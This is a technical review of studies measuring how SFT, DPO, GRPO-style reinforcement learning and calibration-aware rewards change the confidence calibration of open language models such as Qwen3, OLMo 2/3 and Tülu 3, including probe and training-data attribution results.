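Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on 35,000 examples from classification, mathematics and trivia tasks. For reinforcement learning they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. The model writes several answers to a question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

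$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. The paper's theory also covers PPO, but its experiment does not.

On classification tasks, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the labels. On the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over seven tests.

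| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degrade confidence, but neither raised ECE above its starting value, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Alibaba had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment shows that SFT can repair an overconfident model but not what GRPO or DPO would do to a well-calibrated one.

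SFT also had an advantage in how the researchers measured confidence. The training set included the "is this answer correct?" questions, with right and wrong answers mixed. Suppose that answers of some recognizable kind are right with probability *p*, and the model says "Yes" with probability *c*. By the likelihood argument, SFT's loss is lowest at *c* = *p*. GRPO paid 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for an incorrect one, so the expected reward was

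$$pc+(1-p)(1-c)=(1-p)+(2p-1)\,c.$$

This is linear in *c*, so the best policy is to always say "Yes" when *p* is above one half and always say "No" when it is below. The TriviaQA results fit this closely. The researchers sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups, and the table shows four from the middle.

| Group | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: confidence | SFT: accuracy | SFT: confidence |
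|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 30% | 0.00 | 23% | 0.31 |
| 5th | 44% | 0.01 | 44% | 0.46 |
| 6th | 67% | 0.96 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 7th | 79% | 1.00 | 81% | 0.78 |

The GRPO model's confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 near 50% accuracy. The starting model's confidence jumped too early, reaching 0.98 in a group with 34% accuracy. The later jump probably explains why GRPO lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.255 to 0.191. The paper attributes the lower ECE to higher accuracy, but that can't be the reason on this test because accuracy hardly changed.

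The three runs used the same questions and correct answers. In the DPO pairs, the rejected answer was a random wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia questions, an empty string. Real preference data contain plausible wrong answers, so the result may not apply to DPO as developers use it.

### The final answer token

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues ran a similar comparison at Amazon in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using multiple-choice questions and classification of content as safe or unsafe. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per task, and tested them on those datasets and two unfamiliar ones. They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token. The table averages results across the three models and four test sets.

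| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.1% | 18.2% |
| After SFT | 83.2% | 6.3% |
| After GRPO | 86.0% | 13.3% |
| After GRPO with a calibration term | 86.3% | 8.5% |

GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT did and left the models extremely overconfident, with most probabilities close to 1. Accuracy rose by 5.9 points and ECE fell by 5.0, so average confidence can hardly have changed, and the models must already have been overconfident before GRPO.

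The SFT models answered immediately, because the datasets contain no reasoning to imitate, while the GRPO models reasoned first. The answer format therefore changed along with the objective, and a test by the researchers suggests that the format matters a great deal. They took questions on which a model had given its chosen label a probability close to 1, and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different label. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

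The final token apparently just copies a decision already made in the reasoning, so its probability measures how plainly the reasoning states a conclusion and is a poor guide to whether that conclusion is right. A model could still be uncertain, because a second attempt at reasoning might lead to another label, and sampled confidence would detect that. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were underconfident by this measure when they reasoned on mathematics problems. A finding that RLVR leaves models overconfident may therefore depend on how the researchers measured confidence.

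Yaldiz and colleagues also sampled 64 attempts per question from the starting models. In 95% to 99.9% of the attempts, the final token had a probability above 0.99. GRPO can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, so it had very few attempts with lower confidence to reinforce. A KL penalty hardly helped. On one test, it lowered the smallest model's ECE from 24.4% to 23.1%.

The remedy adds a small loss on the final token. The target gives the chosen label full probability if the answer is right, and gives all *K* labels equal probability if it is wrong. For answers that are right with probability *a*, the loss is lowest when the chosen label's probability is $a+(1-a)/K$. With four options and *a* = 0.6, that is 0.7, so minimizing this loss reduces overconfidence but doesn't produce exact calibration.

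### Rising confidence during RLVR

The starting models in the Amazon study had little room to become more confident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a clearer increase while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The model's average token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

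It is less clear whether calibration got worse. Average ECE over five mathematics tests fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The researchers therefore emphasize a second measure, positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Both values are larger than the corresponding ECE, which is impossible under the paper's formula because it adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so the researchers must have calculated the measure differently. The drop in token-probability AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749 is better evidence of harm.

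Ma and colleagues argue that a correctness-only reward pushes all the probability onto a single response. The reward allows this but doesn't require it, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses gets the same reward. Certainty is also well calibrated on training questions that the model always gets right. It becomes overconfidence when the model is just as certain on questions it gets wrong, much as in SFT on easy questions.

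Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, offer a theory of why the ranking of answers can get worse. For a right and a wrong answer to the same question, let *t* be the average log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The ranking is correct when *t* is positive. They prove that GRPO, without its clipping and its division by the standard deviation, has the same gradient as the loss −*t*.

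A linear loss gives as much credit for widening a gap that is already large as for correcting a wrong order. Suppose one version of a model has gaps of 2 and −0.2 on two pairs, and another has gaps of 0.8 on both. The first has the higher average gap, 0.9 against 0.8, so the linear loss favors it, although it ranks only one pair correctly. The paper replaces −*t* with

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-t/\tau}\bigr),$$

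where τ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss bends. With τ = 1, the average loss is 0.46 for the first version and 0.37 for the second, so training now favors the correct ranking.

The theorem shows that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve the ranking, but it doesn't prove that the ranking must decline. In the paper's GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, the ranking declined steadily while accuracy rose. On AIME 2025, the 7B model had an AUROC of 0.54 after GRPO and 0.79 after training with the new loss, at similar accuracy. Both runs started from the same model and used the same 20,000 problems, so this comparison isolates the effect of the objective better than any comparison with SFT. The new method also discards some responses as noise, but discarding them under ordinary GRPO did not improve the ranking.

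These AUROC figures compare several attempts at the same question. They don't show whether the model is more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, or whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

### Confidence at different points in the reasoning

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found that no objective was best throughout. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first used SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, the second used GRPO, and the third used on-policy distillation, in which the model generates its own solutions and is trained to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token.

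Confidence here measures how strongly the model concentrates its probability on a few candidate tokens. The researchers tested whether it was useful for three decisions:

- **Before reasoning**: does confidence at the first token predict whether the model will solve the problem?
- **During reasoning**: does stopping attempts when confidence drops raise the accuracy of the attempts that remain?
- **After reasoning**: does a majority vote among the most confident 10% of attempts beat a vote among all of them?

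| Training | First-token AUROC | AIME 2024 accuracy, full budget → 30% of tokens | Average vote accuracy, all attempts → top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.526 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

On-policy distillation gave the best confidence signal before reasoning, SFT during it, and GRPO after it. SFT's lead is narrow, and on MATH500, an easier test, distillation gained more from early stopping. Before reasoning, the GRPO model was more confident on problems it would fail than on those it would solve, but it was the only one of the three models whose confidence in its finished attempts improved the vote.

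The confidence traces suggest why. In the GRPO model, confidence is similar for right and wrong attempts at first, then diverges once the model has settled on an approach. In the distilled model, confidence eventually becomes higher for wrong attempts than for right ones. This is compatible with the Amazon diagnosis, because confidence averaged over a whole attempt can carry information that confidence at the final token lacks.

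This result is harder to reconcile with the falling AUROC that Wang and colleagues measured under GRPO. The two studies used different starting models, training settings and confidence formulas, so the direction of the effect may depend on any of these. The three-stage comparison also varied the data, because all three stages used the same problems but only SFT and distillation learned from a stronger model. Li and colleagues tested how well confidence ranks problems and attempts, so their results don't establish which version has the lowest ECE.

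### Adding a Brier score to the reward

RLVR's reward can be changed so that stated confidence counts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

$$R=\mathbb 1_{\text{correct}}-\bigl(q-\mathbb 1_{\text{correct}}\bigr)^2,$$

where the indicator is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of that answer. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward depends on *q* as follows.

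| Stated confidence | Correctness-only reward | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The correctness-only reward is the same in every row, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one number to another. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the expected RLCR reward is

$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is always highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that its answer is correct, whereas PPO-C's linear reward favors a confidence of 0 or 1. At *q* = *p*, the expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

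This second property depends on the scoring rule. With the Brier term alone, a model could score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, whereas an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, would average −0.24. The correctness term removes that incentive. It would not be enough if a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, because the 60% answer would average about −0.07, still below the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

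Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They ran a separate experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Training set and method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
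| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA at about the same accuracy. The improvement was smaller on other datasets, where its ECE was still high at 0.21. The RLVR model's ECE and Brier score on HotpotQA were both 0.37, the same as its error rate, as they would be for a model that gave 100% confidence to every answer.

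The RLVR model was not trained to state its confidence, and RLCR's prompt also asked the model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number. Giving the RLVR model the same instructions at test time lowered its HotpotQA ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. The reward therefore accounts for most of the difference in calibration.

In the mathematics experiment, the researchers also fine-tuned one version on 500 analyses of uncertainty before RLCR. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the analyses, which included no confidence scores. This SFT step lowered ECE on other datasets from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy there from 50.9% to 43.8%.

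RLCR may reduce accuracy on hard problems. Ma and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, which then scored 32.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for a GRPO model that also stated its confidence. The average difference over five tests was only 0.9 points. Their alternative applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate calibration reward only to the confidence score. Its average accuracy was 60.8% and its ECE was 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

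### How much the objective could explain

Changing the training objective can affect calibration as much as changing the data, or more. SFT and GRPO differed in ECE by 0.10 in the experiment by Xie and colleagues and by 0.07 in the Amazon study. RLVR and RLCR differed by 0.34 on HotpotQA. In the earlier dataset comparison, OpenHermes and the Tülu 3 mixture differed by 0.13 on Gemma but by about 0.01 or less on Mistral and Llama. A gap of 0.1 in ECE between two model families could therefore come entirely from their training objectives.

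Different training objectives are most plausible as the cause of a calibration difference between two model families when one family stopped after SFT and the other continued to RLVR. They are a much less plausible cause of differences among Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which all went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Among these, the objective could matter only through details such as the strength of the KL penalty or the length of each stage.

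The same objective can also have opposite effects on calibration. SFT lowered ECE to 0.034 when Xie and colleagues trained on questions like those in the test, but SFT on OpenHermes greatly raised Gemma's ECE. Knowing that a developer used SFT is therefore not enough to predict the model's calibration.

The experiments also provide better evidence on how training repairs calibration than on how it damages it. Every experiment here that reports ECE started from a model that was already miscalibrated, as did the 2023 study that found RLHF did no further harm after SFT. To measure how much RLVR or DPO worsens calibration, researchers would need to start from a well-calibrated model and train it on the same questions under each objective. The main results in all six studies also come from Qwen models, whose earlier training data are undisclosed, so other model families may respond differently.

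## Measurements at each training stage of open-data models

Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 come with a checkpoint for every stage of post-training, so researchers can test the same model after SFT, DPO and RLVR and look up the training data for each stage. If calibration gets worse from one checkpoint to the next, the cause lies in the data or training run for that stage.

The cause is hard to narrow down further because each stage changes both the data and the objective. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which compares four checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on a different task, calls such comparisons observational for this reason. The stages also run in sequence, so RLVR acts on a model that DPO has already changed. Li and colleagues and Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by training several copies of one model in parallel on the same questions, but their training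 runs were much smaller than those used for released models.

Open recipes also let researchers rerun a whole pipeline with one part changed. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) ran a treated and a control version of OLMo 2 through the Allen Institute's own SFT, DPO and RLVR scripts to study whether outsiders can tell which documents a model trained on. A calibration study could do the same with two versions of the preference data. The measurements below mostly use the released checkpoints as they are, so they can show when calibration changed but not why.

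### Three readings of confidence in OLMo 2 7B

In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in three ways after each post-training stage of OLMo 2 7B. The models gave brief answers to 11,313 TriviaQA questions, and a language model judged whether each answer was right.

For token-probability confidence, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For stated confidence, they showed the model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. The third measure was semantic entropy, which is based on sampling. They drew ten answers, grouped them by meaning and computed

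$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*. Entropy is zero when all ten answers agree. They rescaled it to a range from 0 to 1 to compute ECE.

| ECE on TriviaQA | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

After SFT, further post-training harmed calibration by the first measure and improved it by the other two. The table doesn't include the base model, which was better calibrated than the later checkpoints by token probability. The base model doesn't provide a similar baseline for stated confidence. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, found that pretrained checkpoints perform poorly when asked to state their confidence without further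 training. The falling ECE of stated confidence therefore shows an improvement only over the SFT model.

A change in accuracy can't explain why the measures moved in opposite directions. Between SFT and RLVR, ECE rose by 0.05 for token probability and fell by 0.095 for stated confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Accuracy is the same for measures applied to the same answers, so it cancels out when we compare them. Under this assumption, average stated confidence fell by about 0.14 relative to average token probability.

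The rise in token-probability ECE fits the theory that preference training sharpens a model's probabilities. The fall in stated-confidence ECE has at least two possible explanations. Tan and colleagues note that this measure depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions, and their prompt required a bare number. OLMo 2's later stages include training on prompts with precise constraints, so the later checkpoints may follow that instruction better. The preference data could also have contributed, since GPT-4o's honesty ratings penalized confident wrong answers. Nobody has tested either explanation on these checkpoints.

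The semantic entropy result is harder to interpret because entropy isn't a probability of being right, and the ECE depends on how entropy is rescaled. One natural rescaling divides it by its maximum, ln 10, and subtracts the result from 1. If ten answers split five and five, that gives a score of 0.70, although neither answer has more than half the votes.

Most of the change in ECE came during DPO, when it shifted by 0.033 for token probability, 0.073 for stated confidence and 0.062 for semantic entropy. The changes from DPO to RLVR were all below 0.025, which is roughly the difference to expect between two training runs on identical data.

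After RLVR, stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than token probability but a worse Brier score (0.272 against 0.247), so it was not the better guide to individual answers.

### Tülu 3 8B from base model to RLVR

Tülu 3 8B went through nearly the same post-training as OLMo 2 7B but started from Llama 3.1. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it at every stage, including the base model, on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. The paper counted the answers whose average token probability was at least 0.95. The error rates below are calculated from these counts.

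| Checkpoint | Right, at 0.95 or more | Wrong, at 0.95 or more | Error rate among these answers | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.2% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% | 1.94 |

A calibrated model should be wrong no more than 5% of the time when it is at least 95% confident. The base model met that standard, and each later checkpoint missed it by a wider margin. The paper emphasizes that the number of confident errors grew almost 14-fold, because the final model gave such confident answers about four times as often as the base model and those answers were about three times as likely to be wrong.

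SFT multiplied the number of confident errors by 4.1, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4. The SFT figure may partly reflect a change of prompt, since the paper's usual setup gives base models worked examples and post-trained models a chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format from three finished assistants, confident errors fell by 47% for Mistral 7B, 59% for Qwen3 8B and 83% for Llama 3 8B. They conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the increase over the base model, but for Qwen and Llama, removing the format eliminated more than half of that increase. The increases from SFT to DPO and from DPO to RLVR don't reflect a change of prompt if the chat format stayed the same.

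Answer length can also distort comparisons between stages. In the Mistral-based Zephyr models, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary words with several natural alternatives lowered its average probability below the 0.95 threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, it made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 versus 1,341). Length is a smaller concern for Tülu 3, whose answers stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens on average.

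The exact figures need replication because the paper's tables give different counts of confident errors for the same Llama 3.1 base model: 63 in the stage comparison, 38 in the main results and 23 in the breakdown by dataset. All three are far below the final Tülu 3 model's 852, so the evidence that errors increased is stronger than the evidence for how much. The OLMo 2 result is in the same direction, with token-probability ECE rising after both DPO and RLVR on a different base model with similar data.

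Training longer on the same data can worsen calibration. Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B assistant with DPO for ten epochs on 3,000 preference pairs. ECE rose from 0.282 after the first epoch to 0.410 after the tenth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. They then changed the loss to stop rewarding a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers beyond a certain limit. Accuracy stayed at 47.6%, but ECE still reached 0.363. The drop in accuracy and the unlimited gap therefore each account for only part of the rise in ECE.

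### Repairing Tülu 3 on multiple-choice questions

Xiao and colleagues also followed the Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B across training stages, using multiple-choice questions. They plot ECE before and after SFT without giving the values, and describe pretrained models in general as well calibrated. They report an ECE of 0.195 for the preference-trained model, which they call the DPO version. However, their link leads to the final Tülu 3 model, so that value probably includes the effect of RLVR.

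The table shows how much their remedies restored calibration. The main test mixes MMLU with medical and elementary science questions like those in the fine-tuning set, while ARC-Challenge is new to the model.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | ECE, main test | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.195 | 0.121 | 62.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.068 | 62.3% |
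| Fine-tuning on the correct letter | 0.024 | 0.069 | 64.1% |
| Fine-tuning on question and letter, with a calibration penalty | 0.090 | 0.081 | 83.4% |

Fine-tuning on the correct letter removed 88% of the calibration error on the main test but only 43% on ARC-Challenge, where temperature scaling did equally well. Most of the improvement on ARC-Challenge may therefore have come from a general lowering of confidence. The ECE of 0.024 after fine-tuning also depends on the number of bins. It rose to 0.044 with 14 bins instead of 10, still far below the 0.186 measured before fine-tuning.

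Fine-tuning on the correct letter didn't undo the benefits of preference training. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model, the win rate was 21.4% before this fine-tuning and 22.6% afterward. Tülu 3 therefore doesn't have to be overconfident on exam questions to give answers that judges prefer.

### Whether post-training erases calibration or hides it

If fine-tuning can restore calibration this easily, the model may never have lost the information it needs. *BaseCal* tests this without retraining the assistant. In the simpler of its two methods, the assistant generates an answer, and the confidence score is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the question.

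The second method tries to get the same score from the assistant's own internal state. Just before a language model assigns probabilities to the next token, it has computed a long vector of numbers, its final hidden state. Tan and colleagues ran both models on the same text and trained a linear map to turn the assistant's vector **h** into the base model's. They then applied the base model's output layer, $U_{\text{base}}$:

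$$c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(U_{\text{base}}(W\mathbf h_{t-1}+\mathbf b)\bigr)[y_t]$$

Here *W* and **b** define the map, $y_t$ is the answer's *t*-th token, and softmax turns the output into probabilities. The map needs up to 10,000 training questions but not their correct answers, and it does not change the assistant's replies. The table gives ECE for the final OLMo 2 7B model.

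| Test | Assistant's own probabilities | Linear map | Base model reading the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| MMLU | 0.247 | 0.053 | 0.047 |
| WebQuestions | 0.364 | 0.197 | 0.159 |
| Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.271 | 0.230 |
| SQuAD | 0.446 | 0.239 | 0.213 |

On every test, the map achieved at least 80% of the improvement from using the base model itself. Calibration remained poor on the last three tests, mainly because the base model's scores for the assistant's answers were poorly calibrated there.

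The map also worked at every stage, with an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.058 after SFT, 0.027 after DPO and 0.031 after RLVR. DPO and RLVR made the assistant's own probabilities less calibrated but did not make the base model's calibration harder to recover.

Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not entirely erase calibration information. This inference is reasonable because a linear map applied to a new question can only use information already in the hidden state. Maps trained on one set of questions also worked about as well on others.

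But much of the hidden information may be in the assistant's ordinary probabilities, which are just too high. On TriviaQA, the map improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.197, and temperature scaling improved it to 0.194. On MMLU, the map reached 0.177, and a temperature chosen to match the base model's probabilities reached 0.190. The map has a practical advantage over ordinary temperature scaling, which needs correct answers to set the temperature and did much worse when the researchers applied it to a different dataset.

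Studies with probes also provide evidence against erasure. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal states. Huang and colleagues trained probes to separate right answers from wrong ones among answers the model gave with at least 0.95 confidence. Near the last layer of Mistral 7B, the probes' AUROC was 0.809 before DPO and 0.804 after ten epochs of it. The paper labels the pre-DPO model as the base model, but the experiment used 2,000 confident errors and the base model made only 97 in the main results, so it is unclear which model produced the answers.

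*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truth probes on OLMo 3 7B and 32B made fewer errors on the post-trained models than on the base models, whatever the number of training labels. In *Decodable In-Context State*, probes on OLMo 2 7B recovered information from earlier in the prompt with an accuracy of 0.787 on the base model and 0.953 after SFT. Accuracy changed little at later stages. Neither study measured calibration, but both found that post-training can make information easier to read from a model's internal states.

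Restoring calibration could help a model like Mistral 7B hedge or decline to answer, but it usually wouldn't supply the correct answer. When Mistral 7B was confidently wrong on PopQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 among the model's candidates.

### OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1

OLMo 3 would be a useful comparison with OLMo 2 because its preference data differ so much, especially in the Think line, where they pair answers from strong and weak models. The calibration study by Wang and colleagues covers OLMo 3 7B and 32B, but only at pretraining checkpoints, from 10% to 100% of the way through, so it can't show how SFT, DPO or RLVR affected the models' calibration or consistency.

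Its method would still suit post-training. Wang and colleagues select questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another answers incorrectly, and test whether confidence is higher for the correct answer. A confidence score based only on how hard a question looks would fail this test, because the question is the same for both checkpoints. For Marin 8B, another open model, they took the ten most likely answers from a beam search and added up the probabilities of those that meant the same thing. This confidence score had an AUROC of 0.886 on all questions from a Jeopardy dataset but only 0.760 on the selected ones. Running this test on the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 could show whether confidence follows changes in which questions the model answers correctly or rises regardless of them.

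*Decodable In-Context State* followed one 7B OLMo 3 RL-Zero model through reinforcement learning on code. Over 2,400 training steps, the model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the accuracy of a probe showed no clear trend. As with calibration in OLMo 2, the model's output got worse without a detectable loss of the underlying information. According to the study, the lack of a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant.

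The cleanest comparison among the released models is between OLMo 3 Think 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think 32B. They share a base model, SFT data and preference data, and differ only in that OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR, so any difference in calibration would have to come from the additional RLVR. None of the studies discussed here has used the pair to test how RLVR affects calibration.

In earlier experiments, token-probability confidence rose during RLVR on Qwen3-8B, so it may be higher in OLMo 3.1 than in OLMo 3. ECE would get worse only if confidence rose by more than accuracy. Both models reason at length before answering, and the probability of the final answer token may be close to 1 for both. Researchers would therefore also need to compare the models' repeated answers and stated confidence. Some of OLMo 3's reinforcement learning uses a language model to score chat replies,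 so the extra weeks of training could also have changed how confidently the model words its answers.

A small difference between the two models could still be ordinary fluctuation during training. The step-by-step RL-Zero checkpoints could help estimate how large that fluctuation is, although they come from a smaller model with a different training history.

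## Tracing stated confidence back to training examples

Comparing checkpoints can show at which training stage a model's stated confidence changed, but one stage may use hundreds of thousands of examples. Researchers use training-data attribution to look for the examples that influenced an output. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) applies an attribution method called TracVC (tracing verbalized confidence) to test whether a model's stated confidence depends more on training text about the question's subject or on text that merely mentions confidence.

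### How TracVC works

The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, giving only the answer. A second prompt asks for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that this answer is correct.
2. A search engine retrieves ten training examples similar to the question and answer (content-related examples) and ten similar to the request for a probability and the number the model gave (confidence-related examples). It ranks them with BM25, a standard formula based on shared words, in which rare words count most.
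3. The researchers compute an influence score for each of the 20 examples.
4. They compare every content-related example with every confidence-related one and count which has the higher score.

The influence score compares loss gradients. A text's loss gradient describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's loss on that text. If two texts have similar gradients, a small training step on one also makes the other more likely. For a training example *d* and a completion consisting of the question *q*, answer *a*, confidence prompt *p* and stated confidence *c*, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

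$$\psi(d\mid c)=\frac{\nabla\ell(w,d)\cdot\nabla\ell(w,(q,a,p,c))}{\lVert\nabla\ell(w,d)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(w,(q,a,p,c))\rVert}$$

Here ℓ is the loss and *w* stands for the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. The content-over-confidence ratio (ccr) then adds up the results over all *n* questions:

$$\mathrm{ccr}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\#\{\text{pairs in which the content-related example scores higher}\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\#\{\text{pairs in which the confidence-related example scores higher}\}}$$

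Suppose the search returned only two examples of each kind. On one question, the content-related examples score 0.20 and 0.05, and the confidence-related ones score 0.10 and 0.02. The content-related example scores higher in three of the four comparisons. On another question, the content-related examples score 0.03 and 0.01, and the confidence-related ones score 0.08 and 0.02, so the content-related example scores higher in only one of the four. The ratio is (3 + 1)/(1 + 3) = 1. With ten examples of each kind, each question contributes 100 comparisons.

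### Results for OLMo and Llama models

Xia and colleagues applied TracVC to 11 models: the final versions and earlier post-training checkpoints of OLMo 7B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 13B and the Llama-based Tülu 3 8B. They used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA, and 817 from TruthfulQA. They searched the pretraining and post-training data separately. The table gives the ratios for the final OLMo models across all five question sets. The last column, calculated from the combined ratio, is the share of comparisons that content-related examples won.

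| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | All data | Won by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo 2 13B may imitate confident language without learning when confidence is justified. The effect is moderate, since content-related examples won 44% of the comparisons.

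Other summaries of the same scores lead to different conclusions. For OLMo 2 13B, the most influential example was a confidence-related pretraining document in more than half of cases, which is consistent with the model's low ratio. But the average score of its ten content-related examples was generally higher than that of its ten confidence-related ones. For OLMo 7B, the most influential example was also usually a confidence-related pretraining document, although its ratio is above 1. Using the ratio is sensible because it reduces the effect of extreme scores, but the conclusion about OLMo 2 13B depends on that choice.

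Later post-training with DPO or RLVR moved the ratio in different directions, raising it for OLMo 7B and Tülu 3 8B but not for either OLMo 2 model. These changes are hard to interpret because the researchers also searched more post-training data at each stage. For an SFT checkpoint they searched only the SFT mixture, and for a DPO checkpoint they also searched the preference data. The ratio could therefore change because the search found different examples, even if the model treated the old ones as before.

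### The gap between OLMo 2 7B and 13B

The most informative result, which the paper does not emphasize, is that OLMo 2 7B and 13B have ratios of 1.72 and 0.80 on their post-training data, even though those data are nearly the same. Both models trained on the same SFT mixture. Walsh and colleagues describe using the same procedure to create the preference data for both models, with 366,700 prompts for the 7B model and 377,700 for the 13B. The main difference is that each preference set includes answers from a development model of the matching size.

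The gap also seems to exist before preference training. Xia and colleagues report that later stages generally did not move a model's ratio across 1. If this holds for both OLMo 2 models, the 13B model's ratio was already below 1 and the 7B model's above 1 after SFT, when their post-training data had been identical up to that point.

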